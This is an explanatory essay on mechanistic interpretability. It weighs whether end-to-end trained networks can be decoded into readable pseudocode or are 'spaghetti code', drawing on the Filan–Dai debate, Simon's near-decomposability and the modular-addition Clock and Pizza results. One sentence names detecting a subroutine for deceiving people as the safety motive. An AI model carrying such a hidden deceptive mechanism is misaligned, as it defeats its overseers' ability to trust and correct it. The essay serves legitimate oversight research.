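# Can a neural network trained end-to-end be read as pseudocode, or is it spaghetti code?

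## What would it mean to read a neural network as pseudocode?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, gives its aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Pseudocode describes an algorithm in steps that a person can read, using named operations that someone could spell out in turn. Researchers disagree about whether such a description is possible for a large network. In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building tools that would produce one. The programmer Wei Dai replied that for a system as capable as a human, the tools would produce spaghetti code, a program whose parts depend on one another in so many ways that nobody can understand any of them alone.

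### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula made of small units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and usually replaces a negative total by zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A layer is a row of neurons that all work on the same inputs, and the next layer takes their outputs as its inputs. The neurons' values on a particular input are the network's activations. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) describes a typical network as, to a first approximation, only two alternating operations, matrix multiplication and thresholding at zero.

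A training program, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights. They start out random. The program measures how wrong the network's output is, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this many times. In end-to-end training, the program adjusts all the weights of a system together to improve one final score, with no separate target for the inner parts. A team could instead train one network to find edges and another to find ears, each on its own labelled examples, and then a third to recognise cats from the outputs of the first two. When the system is trained end-to-end, it gets pictures and the label "cat", and its middle layers end up containing whatever lowered the error. Karpathy counts this as an advantage because developers can join two separately trained modules and then tune them as one. He compares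 this to a web browser that could redesign low-level system instructions to load pages faster, though such a browser might be harder for programmers to maintain.

Most large language models are transformers, and several later results depend on how a transformer passes information between its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a form meant for analysis. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the token's residual stream. Every later layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original list and everything earlier layers have added. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

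The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of ordinary neurons like the one above and works on each token separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. If xⱼ is the stream at token j, a head adds the following to the stream at token i:

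hᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention on token j, W_V selects the information to copy, and W_O determines how to write it at the destination. An analyst can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it moves.

Because all layers share the stream, any layer can use what any earlier layer wrote. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream is like a small block of shared memory that every routine can write to. But each head works with only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads that use different slices need not interact. The design therefore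 allows parts to be either tangled together or cleanly separated. To find out what a part contributes, researchers often ablate it, which means they switch it off or fix it at an average value and see what the network loses.

### Filan's proposal

Filan called his goal "mechanistic transparency". He wanted tools that take a network trained for some task and output something like pseudocode for its algorithm, which the developers could read and understand without running the system. The pseudocode may use primitives, which are named operations such as "sort", "argmax" (pick the option with the highest value) or "detect cats". Each primitive must in turn reduce to pseudocode of the same kind, and so on, ideally until each remaining piece of the original network is small enough that someone could understand its behaviour with pen and paper within an hour.

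The pseudocode has to be faithful. If you replace every primitive with its own pseudocode, and repeat until there is nothing left to expand, you should get the original network, or one so close to it that the differences don't matter. Filan allowed the tools to modify the network slightly to make it easier to analyse, as long as it still performs about as well. He added that the developers should then presumably deploy the reconstructed network, since the pseudocode explains that one exactly.

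Faithfulness alone is cheap, though. Filan's example is an image classifier with 256 layers and this description:

output = f2(f1(input))

where f1 is the action of the first 128 layers and f2 the action of the other 128. Nothing here is false. The description is short and exact, and it has two parts with a single connection between them. It is also worthless, because f1 is about as opaque as the whole network was. Nor does it help to go on halving: eight rounds of it lead down to 256 single layers, with numbers for names. Anyone can cut a network anywhere, and the cuts are useful only where they separate operations that a person can recognise. In the good case that Filan had in mind, edge detectors feed detectors of floppy ears, spheres and textures, and those combine in reasonable ways into a judgement about what the picture shows.

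He also wanted the description to expose repetition. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Even if someone wrote out the network as though every connection were independent, the tools should still be able to find the filter, which a programmer would write once and call many times.

The purpose was safety. Developers could look for an undesirable property, such as a subroutine for deceiving people, without first building a well-sealed environment in which to watch the system act. Filan restated the idea in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), where he clarified that the method must inform the developers but need not inform the public. He also ruled out using a machine-learning system to do the reading unless that system was already transparent and verified.

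Filan did not expect every primitive to be understandable with pen and paper. People find it hard to say how they recognise a laptop, but they can describe what they do once they know it is there. Similarly, the pseudocode for a network that plays Tetris might call a primitive "locate the T-shaped piece", which researchers would have to study by other means, such as images generated to show what excites a given neuron. From the pseudocode, they would still know where the primitive is in the network and how the rest of the network uses it. This considerably relaxes the one-hour standard, at least for perception.

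A network's weights and wiring determine every output, so anybody with enough paper could do the sums by hand. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an essay that discusses Filan's idea, suggests why this does not count as understanding. It starts from Zachary Lipton's definition, on which a model is interpretable if a person can step through its procedure in reasonable time and arrive at the same answer. That excludes any program that plays a game better than people do, even if its method is well understood. One such method is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by sampling many possible continuations. The essay therefore proposes a different test, in which a person studies the algorithm for a few hours and then has to carry it out without the material, using only a pen and blank paper. A person could do this for tree search, very slowly, but not for a large image classifier,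 because they would have to memorise the weights.

A commenter on the essay objected that a large decision tree also fails this test, although each of its steps is a yes-or-no question. The objection seems right, and it matters for Filan's proposal because a description can be readable at every line and still be too long for anyone to hold in mind.

### Dai's reply

Dai observed that it is often easier to write new code than to understand someone else's, especially when the other person optimised the code for something other than readability. He once couldn't figure out a bug in compression code that Crypto++ had taken from another author's program, so he rewrote the code completely. The new version was easier to follow but significantly slower. He expected the same trade-off in machine learning, where measuring human understanding takes a lot of resources, so training for it does too, and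 is likely to reduce performance.

Dai considered a human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the range of intellectual tasks people handle) produced by something like deep learning and optimised only for capability. He guessed that anyone who tried to interpret it as pseudocode would end up with "so many modules with so many interactions between them" that no person or team could understand it. The result would be spaghetti code, with the training process as its superintelligent author.

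Dai's claim is narrower than the slogan "neural networks are spaghetti code". Completely decoding a small network would not refute it, though it might change how likely it is to be true. The claim also doesn't cover networks trained partly for readability. Dai said separately, and more tentatively, that optimising for capability and understandability together is a much harder problem, "maybe even an impossible one". His claim is about human readers, and he left open whether an AI system, or people working with AI assistants, could follow the code. He predicted that the network would have too many modules, not that it would have none.

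Dai did see one use for Filan's tools. If developers build an AGI out of separately trained modules, they could try to read some of the smaller ones that matter most for safety. Filan replied that he was more ambitious because he feared this plan might not work. Developers might train many small modules for concrete tasks, then not know how to combine them into an AGI, or have to combine a huge number and hope that the errors don't cascade. Or they might train a few large modules, which would be hard to interpret. He would have been satisfied with the small modules and hoped somebody was working on them. His own approach was to regularise, which means adding a term to the training score that favours some kinds of network over others. He thought there might be a relatively simple quantity, which he didn't specify in his reply, that makes networks understandable when training rewards it.

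The phrase "no human or team" raises a further difficulty, which came up in the discussion of Filan's 2020 essay. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said he did not understand how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, even though he had a lot of training in computer science and people had designed laptops to be understandable and written good textbooks about them. Filan replied that he was asking only for transparency to the developers, which as far as he knew was possible for laptops. Shah wrote back that he would be shocked if anyone could follow how a laptop loads a website down to the individual logic gates.

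Both could be right. Each part of a laptop has someone who understands it, and the parts connect through interfaces simple enough that nobody has to understand the whole laptop. But a team can divide up the work of reading a network only if each member can understand one piece without knowing all the others, and Dai expected that they couldn't.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Programmers do sometimes recover readable code from unreadable code. A compiler translates the source code that people write into a binary, a long run of machine instructions, usually without the original names and comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work back. Chris Olah, who began one of the first systematic efforts to take networks apart in this way, develops the parallel in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022):

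| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a direction in the space of activations |

Comparing a neural network to a program helps with a worry about scale. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand an image classifier by trying every image. The same is true of ordinary programs, but reverse engineers can understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are also very large, and people have often understood those eventually. Olah expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as difficult as reverse-engineering a large,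 complicated program.

It also suggests starting with the variables. The line y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names and, before assigning any, has to work out which stretches of memory make up a variable. This is often easy, because processors work on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing in a byte. Olah sees a similar pressure in networks. The thresholding step acts on each neuron separately, which favors using a neuron for a single feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents.

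Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A weight attached to such a neuron has no single meaning, which is why Olah prioritizes features over modules. He argues that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings would be terrifying. If he is right, a reader has to find the variables before trying to untangle Dai's modules.

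A trained network differs from an ordinary binary because nobody ever wrote a readable version of it. A binary is compiled from source code, with functions and variables chosen by a person who had to be able to work on it again later, so a reverse engineer knows that a readable version once existed. Karpathy suggests that a network's source code is its dataset and architecture, which training compiles into the final network. But a developer who recovered that "source" would have only the labelled pictures and wiring diagram she started with, and would be no closer to knowing how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), borrows Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it in, whereas nothing in ordinary training favours mechanisms that people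 can read. Success with binaries is therefore good evidence that people can understand very large programs without names or comments, but much weaker evidence that a trained network contains anything like functions and variables to name.

The order of execution is easier to follow in a neural network than in spaghetti code, which originally meant code that jumps back and forth between distant lines, so that a reader loses track of what runs next. Karpathy notes that each pass through a typical network takes the same amount of computation, without the branching paths of a large conventional program. Any tangle must be in how the network's parts depend on each other's outputs.

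Filan and Dai were thus disagreeing about several questions. Does a trained network divide into parts, in some better sense than a cut at layer 128? Can a person say what each part does? Can a person or a team follow how so many parts interact? And is the resulting account true, so that someone could put it in the network's place and get the same behaviour? The answers can differ. The formula f2(f1(input)) is exactly true and has parts that interact trivially, but it doesn't tell a reader what either part does. The label "detects cats" is readable, but it is wrong if the neuron also responds to cars. Dai's guess assumes that there are parts and is mostly about their number and interactions, so it could still be right even if people learned to name every part of a large model.

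## Why would end-to-end training produce spaghetti code, and why might it not?

Dai's argument took only a few sentences, and it is easier to assess with the steps written out:

- Training for capability alone rewards the network's score and nothing else.
- Training can reward understandability only if someone measures it, which is expensive because it takes people's time.
- Code that people can understand usually performs worse than code written without that constraint.
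- A human-level system would have very many modules, with very many interactions between them.

The first step is true by definition, because Dai was describing a system trained only for capability. The other three are empirical claims, and he offered little evidence for them.

The argument also has a gap, because a network could turn out readable even if nothing in training rewards readability. Most racehorses are brown, though nobody breeds them for their color. Readable networks might happen to be the ones that score well, or the ones that training reaches first. Dai therefore also needs to show that most of the high-scoring networks training can reach are tangled. The expense of measuring understandability and the loss of performance explain why developers who wanted a readable network might fail to get one, but they don't support this further premise.

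Dai's evidence that clear code performs worse is his own rewrite of the compression routine in Crypto++, a cryptography library. His note at the top of *zdeflate.cpp* calls the new version "less clever, but hopefully more understandable and maintainable". This is a single case, and it is slightly awkward for his argument because the slower, clearer version was the one he could fix.

Filan hoped that the trade-off would be milder for networks. His 2020 essay cited work arguing that many different models perform about equally well on the same task, so some of them may be readable. Shah objected that, by the same reasoning, there are many NBA players, "meaning that ones who are short can be found". Filan conceded that having many models doesn't guarantee that any are readable. The essay also cited a method that trains networks so that small decision trees can represent them. Shah pointed out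 that when the task was to recognise a class of speech sounds, the ordinary network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Filan agreed that the method didn't work very well, but noted that the paper was the first of its kind.

Filan's plan was to reward some simple quantity that a computer could calculate at every training step, which would avoid the work of measuring understandability. Shah granted that training can easily raise or lower such a quantity, but he saw no particular reason why a more mathematical definition should lead to networks that people understand better.

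The claim about scale has the least support, though many people share the intuition. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes most complicated processes as "fascinating, complex, and kinda horrifying" when you look closely. A codebase seems to run smoothly until you read the code. But programmers do maintain horrifying codebases, so Dai's argument requires something worse than messy code.

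### Counting the interactions

Suppose a network has n modules and someone has already explained each one on its own. If any two may interact, a reader has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. If the effect of one module on another can depend on a third, there are also n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. But if each module interacts with only five others, there are only 5n/2 pairs. The table gives the totals and the working time, assuming one hour per interaction and 2,000 working hours a year.

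| Modules | Links, if each touches five others | Pairs, if all may interact | Triples, if all may interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 (about 1 person-year) | 499,500 (250 person-years) | 166 million (83,000 person-years) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 million (1,250 person-years) | 500 billion (250 million person-years) | 170 million billion (over 80 trillion person-years) |

A thousand modules form half a million pairs, which 250 people could check in a year. Dai's conclusion therefore requires either far more modules or interactions among three or more at once. Neither seems far-fetched for a human-level system. But if a million modules had only five links each, checking the links would take about as much work as a large engineering project.

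A small number of links is not quite enough, because it also matters where they go. If each module's five links lead to random places, a change in one module can directly affect five others, then up to 20 more at the next step, then 80, then 320, and by the fifth step it can reach nearly all of a thousand modules. To understand one module, a person may then have to know about all the rest. If the links mostly stay within small groups, the effects of a change mostly stay there too, and a team can divide the groups among its members. A transformer's design permits either arrangement, and Filan and Dai mainly disagree about which one training produces.

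### Shah and Filan on the cost

In the discussion of Filan's 2020 essay, Shah argued that in the best case networks are "nice and modular" and the effort of understanding them grows in proportion to their size. He thought it more likely to grow faster than that, because he doubted that people could easily identify modules even where they exist. Human effort would then make up a growing share of the cost of building a system. He said it already made up over 99% of the cost of a mechanistically transparent image classifier, because Olah and his colleagues had spent several years on one network and were "maybe getting close" to understanding it.

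Filan said the argument about growth seemed basically right, which was why he was researching how to make networks modular and how to find their modules. But he didn't see why growth in proportion to size would be so bad. Shah had suggested that understanding a network might still cost 100 times as much as building it. Filan agreed that this would probably be too expensive, but thought any estimate based on the image classifier work would be too high, because that work had taught researchers what to look for.

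Shah answered that he had made up the figure of 100, and an estimate based on the actual work would be much worse. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. People had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. He then listed training costs he had left out: up to a factor of two for the researchers' time, another two for trial runs, and maybe ten for collecting the data. Including all of these still leaves a ratio of 1,250.

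Those numbers describe a first attempt on a cheap network, so they don't settle how the ratio changes with size. Filan guessed that the cost of training also grows faster than the network does. A rough calculation in the same discussion used published scaling laws for language models, in which the error falls as C^(−0.05) when computing cost C is the limit and as N^(−0.08) when the number of weights N is the limit. If the two can be equated, which the comment called "not at all obvious", then

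C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

A network with 100 times as many weights would take nearly 1,600 times as much computation to train. If the work of understanding it grew only a hundredfold, understanding would take less effort relative to training. Shah found the estimate reasonable and agreed that this could happen in principle, but he doubted that it would.

The doubt depends on how the number of interactions grows with the size of the network. If the number of modules grows in proportion to the number of weights, N, and each module has a fixed number of links, the work grows as N, which is slower than N^1.6. If every pair of modules matters, the work grows as N², which is faster. So a network with local interactions could become relatively easier to read as it grew, while a tangled one would become impractical to read.

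Shah had other objections that don't depend on size. One was that all abstractions leak, meaning that details left out of a simplified account can still affect the result. As a developer adds layers of abstraction to understand a network, the gaps could hide exactly the problems she is looking for. Programmers produce bugs even when they write every line themselves and presumably understand it. Filan answered that developers could change the network. Once they have a model of how a module works, and would be satisfied if it worked that way, they can train the module to fit the model more closely. He hoped that if they retrained the modules independently, the remaining errors would be uncorrelated and would make the system perform worse rather than fail catastrophically. Shah suspected that abstractions leak because no good leak-free ones exist, in which case the retraining wouldn't work very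 well. Neither had a test to support their view, and Filan's hope about uncorrelated errors seems optimistic if all the modules learned from the same data.

Shah also expected the work to become harder once systems surpass people, because researchers would lack the concepts they need. Filan could think of no way around this, though he noted that people could reuse any new concepts they learned. He was less worried about unfamiliar kinds of input, because specialists usually know what a system's inputs mean and can work forwards from the first modules once they understand them. Shah replied that systems would surpass people much sooner in fields such as protein folding than with images. He thought image classifiers were probably among the easier networks to read, and mentioned a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as something harder. Filan disagreed, because he thought planning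 was much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that someone could write down.

Filan replied to Shah's laptop example that people don't need to understand a laptop down to the gates. They need to understand the intermediate subsystems and how they combine, and can treat lower-level faults as a uniform random error rate. Shah withdrew the example, since he had meant only that this kind of understanding is hard, not that one person must have all of it. But he added that engineers understand laptops because they built them from parts that somebody already understood. A team could build networks the same way, by training small modules, studying them and combining them into larger ones, though Shah thought that giving up end-to-end training would make the result much less competitive. A network trained end-to-end is more like a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day"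 before anyone had made one. Filan's proposal works only if such a network has subsystems that someone can find.

### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems usually have such subsystems. He observed that cells form tissues, tissues form organs, companies have departments, and books have chapters. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible.

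His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. It is large if the two share a partition, at most a small number ε if the wall of a room separates them, and zero if they don't touch. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature throughout the building.

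The same property would make a network readable. However dense a module was inside, the rest of the network would depend on it only through some summary, such as whether there is a cat in the picture. A team could then treat the module as a primitive and leave its interior to a specialist. Simon generalised this into the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. On this view, most natural systems belong in the column of the table above with few links.

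Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems, and he explained why they are nonetheless common with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part added, Tempus finishes a watch on 0.99^1000 of his attempts, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he succeeds on 0.99^10 of his attempts at them, or about nine in ten, and loses much less work each time he fails. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. He concluded that, among complex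 forms, the ones with stable parts are those that had time to evolve.

This argument doesn't carry over well to gradient descent, the method of repeated small changes to every weight that trains most networks. Hora has an advantage because interruptions destroy unfinished work, but a half-trained network keeps its progress between steps. In another of Simon's examples, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Evolution by random changes likewise benefits greatly when a problem can be split into parts and solved separately. Gradient descent gets similar feedback on every weight at every step, even when the best setting of one weight depends on all the others. It can therefore make progress on tangled designs that blind search would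 fail to find, so a working network is weaker evidence of separate parts than a living organism is.

Simon also raised a difficulty for his own view, writing that if important complex systems exist that are not hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. People might therefore find hierarchies everywhere because those are the systems they can see. Researchers who look for modules in networks and publish the ones they find could likewise overestimate how modular networks are.

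### Modules that evolve in simulations

Simulated evolution shows that selection alone doesn't produce modules. Genetic algorithms repeatedly copy the better designs in a population with random changes, and *Evolution of Modularity* calls the designs they produce "a mess". It contrasts them with living things, in which biologists can fuse part of one protein to another and find that it still works, or give a fly legs in place of antennae by manipulating specific genes. Since a genetic algorithm typically selects for performance on a fixed task, this supports Dai's missing premise.

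*Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) proposed that changing environments explain the difference. Suppose a network first has to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right of a small image, and later whether there is an object on either side. The goal changes, but detecting an object on each side remains useful. Networks that evolved while the goal switched back and forth became modular, because a network with separate detectors needs only a small change after each switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations, which also suggested why such changes can greatly speed up evolution.

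The effect seems to depend on the details. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations of hosts and parasites in which the targets also alternated, but modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. The evidence from nature is also unsettled. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions an earlier finding that bacteria in more variable habitats have more modular metabolisms.

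Ordinary training mixes many kinds of example together rather than switching between goals on a schedule, so one set of weights has to handle them all. A closer biological parallel is the mechanism in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, where a single genotype must produce new patterns of gene activity while preserving the old ones. Modules help because they allow a change that serves one pattern without disrupting the others. A language model that learns French without forgetting arithmetic faces a similar problem. But *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* found that selection for a second pattern increases modularity more in networks with few connections, whereas a standard neural network layer starts training with all its connections in place.

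Modules can also evolve when the goal never changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks with eight inputs to report whether there was an object on both sides of an image. In one set of runs, selection favoured performance alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with a shorter total connection length, though length affected selection only a quarter of the time. They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance, using the division into groups that gives the highest score.

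After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. In 56% of the runs with the cost, the modules also matched the task, in that the best division of the network put the left and right inputs in different groups. This never happened without the cost. When Clune and colleagues changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side", networks evolved with the cost typically took 3 generations to adapt, and those evolved without it took 65. A cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results.

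Two findings from this experiment bear on Dai's premises. Clune and colleagues searched for the best networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout, including many that were tangled and had high connection costs. So, at least on this task, selecting for performance alone would not push evolution away from tangled networks, which is what Dai's guess requires. But adding a connection cost did not reduce performance. The typical network evolved with it was perfect, while the typical network evolved without it answered 98% of cases correctly, perhaps because it had more connections to get right. A computer can easily calculate connection cost, and selecting for a low one produced recognisable parts and better scores, which is what Filan was hoping for.

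This result may not hold for large models. Clune and colleagues' task has an obvious left and right half, and nobody knows whether a language model's abilities divide so neatly. They mention an earlier study of networks that learned rather than evolved, in which shorter connections went with more modularity, but other researchers didn't get the same result with other learning algorithms. Ordinary training also doesn't penalise connections. A connection in a brain takes up space and energy, but on standard hardware, multiplying by a weight of zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Developers often penalise large weights, but the usual penalty shrinks weights without removing them. To get the effect that Clune and colleagues found, developers would probably have to add a penalty for connections.

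Modules might come from the data instead. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, describes how structure in the training data can shape how training proceeds, and thereby the model's internal structure. If the world is nearly decomposable, as Simon believed, then so to some extent are pictures and texts about it, and a network may predict them better by dividing up its work in a similar way. This is the best theoretical reason to expect modules from plain end-to-end training. The network still might not keep the modules separate, since two unrelated subjects can share neurons.

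### A circuit that no engineer would design

The best-known example supporting Dai's view is a circuit evolved in the 1990s by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. He used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, using a block of 100 cells and no clock. Engineers normally use a clock to keep a circuit's parts in step, so that they can treat signals as clean ones and zeros. Thompson tested every candidate circuit on the real chip and scored it only on its output.

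After several thousand generations the circuit worked almost perfectly, but it was very hard to explain. Thompson fixed the cells at constant values one at a time to see which mattered. Some did, even though no path in the wiring led from them to the output. They presumably acted through physical effects the wiring diagram leaves out, such as interactions through the power supply or stray electrical coupling. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the same chip.

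In this real case, a search process that rewarded only performance produced something that breaks the rules engineers rely on to keep parts separate. But a neural network's weights and wiring fully specify its calculation, so its parts can't interact in ways its diagram leaves out. They affect each other only through numbers that a researcher can record, and the network gives nearly the same outputs on another machine.

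A network could still depend on a great many tiny effects that any readable summary would leave out. But as Filan pointed out in his original proposal, developers can often round a network's weights to far fewer digits with little loss of performance, which suggests that nothing crucial depends on the last digits. Thompson's circuit probably wouldn't have worked after a comparable change. However, rounding only shows that the individual connections don't have to be exact, and a network in which every module influences every other could tolerate it just as well.

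## Have any trained networks been turned into readable programs?

Researchers have turned several trained networks into readable programs, but all of those networks are small and each learned a single formal task. The best-known does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two numbers and returns the remainder when the sum is divided by 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network and then worked out its algorithm. It is a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a kind of delayed jump that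 researchers call grokking.

### Addition by rotation

The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, so moving from one number to the next means turning by k/113 of a full circle. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of each input's angle, at each frequency. Writing w for 2πk/113, these are cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
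2. Combine them to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. The attention and MLP layers do this with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by c's angle, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)), and add up the results for the five frequencies.

The score of answer c is therefore a weighted sum of five waves:

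score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For example, if a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, so the right answer is 17 modulo 113. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. If every weight αₖ is 1, the score is 5. For c = 18, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. The next-highest scores after 17's are about 2.59, for c = 1 and c = 33.

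One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, the answers 9 and 25 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps of 14/113 come to almost one full turn. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so adding the scores puts the right answer clearly ahead.

There is good evidence that the network works this way. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, are enough to rebuild the matrix that converts neurons into scores, with an error under 0.55%. Along each direction, the predicted sine or cosine of the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, the network did slightly better. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores,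 and replacing the scores with the formula reduced the error on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This comes close to what Filan asked for. The pseudocode is short, uses ordinary trigonometry as its primitives, and can replace the network without hurting performance. The network also divides into parts, since most neurons work at a single frequency and the five frequencies are combined only when the scores are added. The account is slightly less complete inside the MLP layer, where the neurons only approximate the multiplication in the second step.

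A programmer would have written (a + b) % 113. That line gives the same outputs as the network but doesn't describe how the network computes them, so it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know what a particular neuron does or how the network might fail.

The result is also less of a problem for Dai than it first appears, because training didn't only reward the score. It also applied weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, and Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not occur without regularisation. Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised the training pairs. The rotation algorithm then grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor, and that accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers. So a simple penalty helped produce a readable network, roughly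 as Filan had hoped.

The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. It notes that they typically derive the measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. They therefore have to decode the trained network before they can measure how its algorithm forms.

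### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task do not all learn the same algorithm, so decoding one network is not enough. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant, regardless of the input. Their example with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. The one with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but then processed them differently.

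It averages the two points, which gives their midpoint, somewhere inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. The score at one frequency is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with neurons that output zero when their total input is negative, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

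With only one circle, the Pizza algorithm can't reliably add two numbers that are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint is the same whether the sum is 8 or 10. The trained network avoids this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues limited it to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

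To check which algorithm the network used, they isolated each circle and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The second number is a little worrying because a researcher who knew only the Clock might have thought the account was mostly right and needed some refinement, when it described the wrong procedure.

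The algorithm a network learns depends on details unrelated to the task. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set at different points between constant and ordinary. As attention moved toward ordinary, the dominant algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, with different circles for each.

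Most of the networks used neither of the two readable algorithms, even though the task was simple. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its first four components matched waves almost perfectly, a strict threshold that probably excludes some nearly circular networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers qualified, and the shares for those with two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or on a curve in three dimensions, which they left for later work to analyze.

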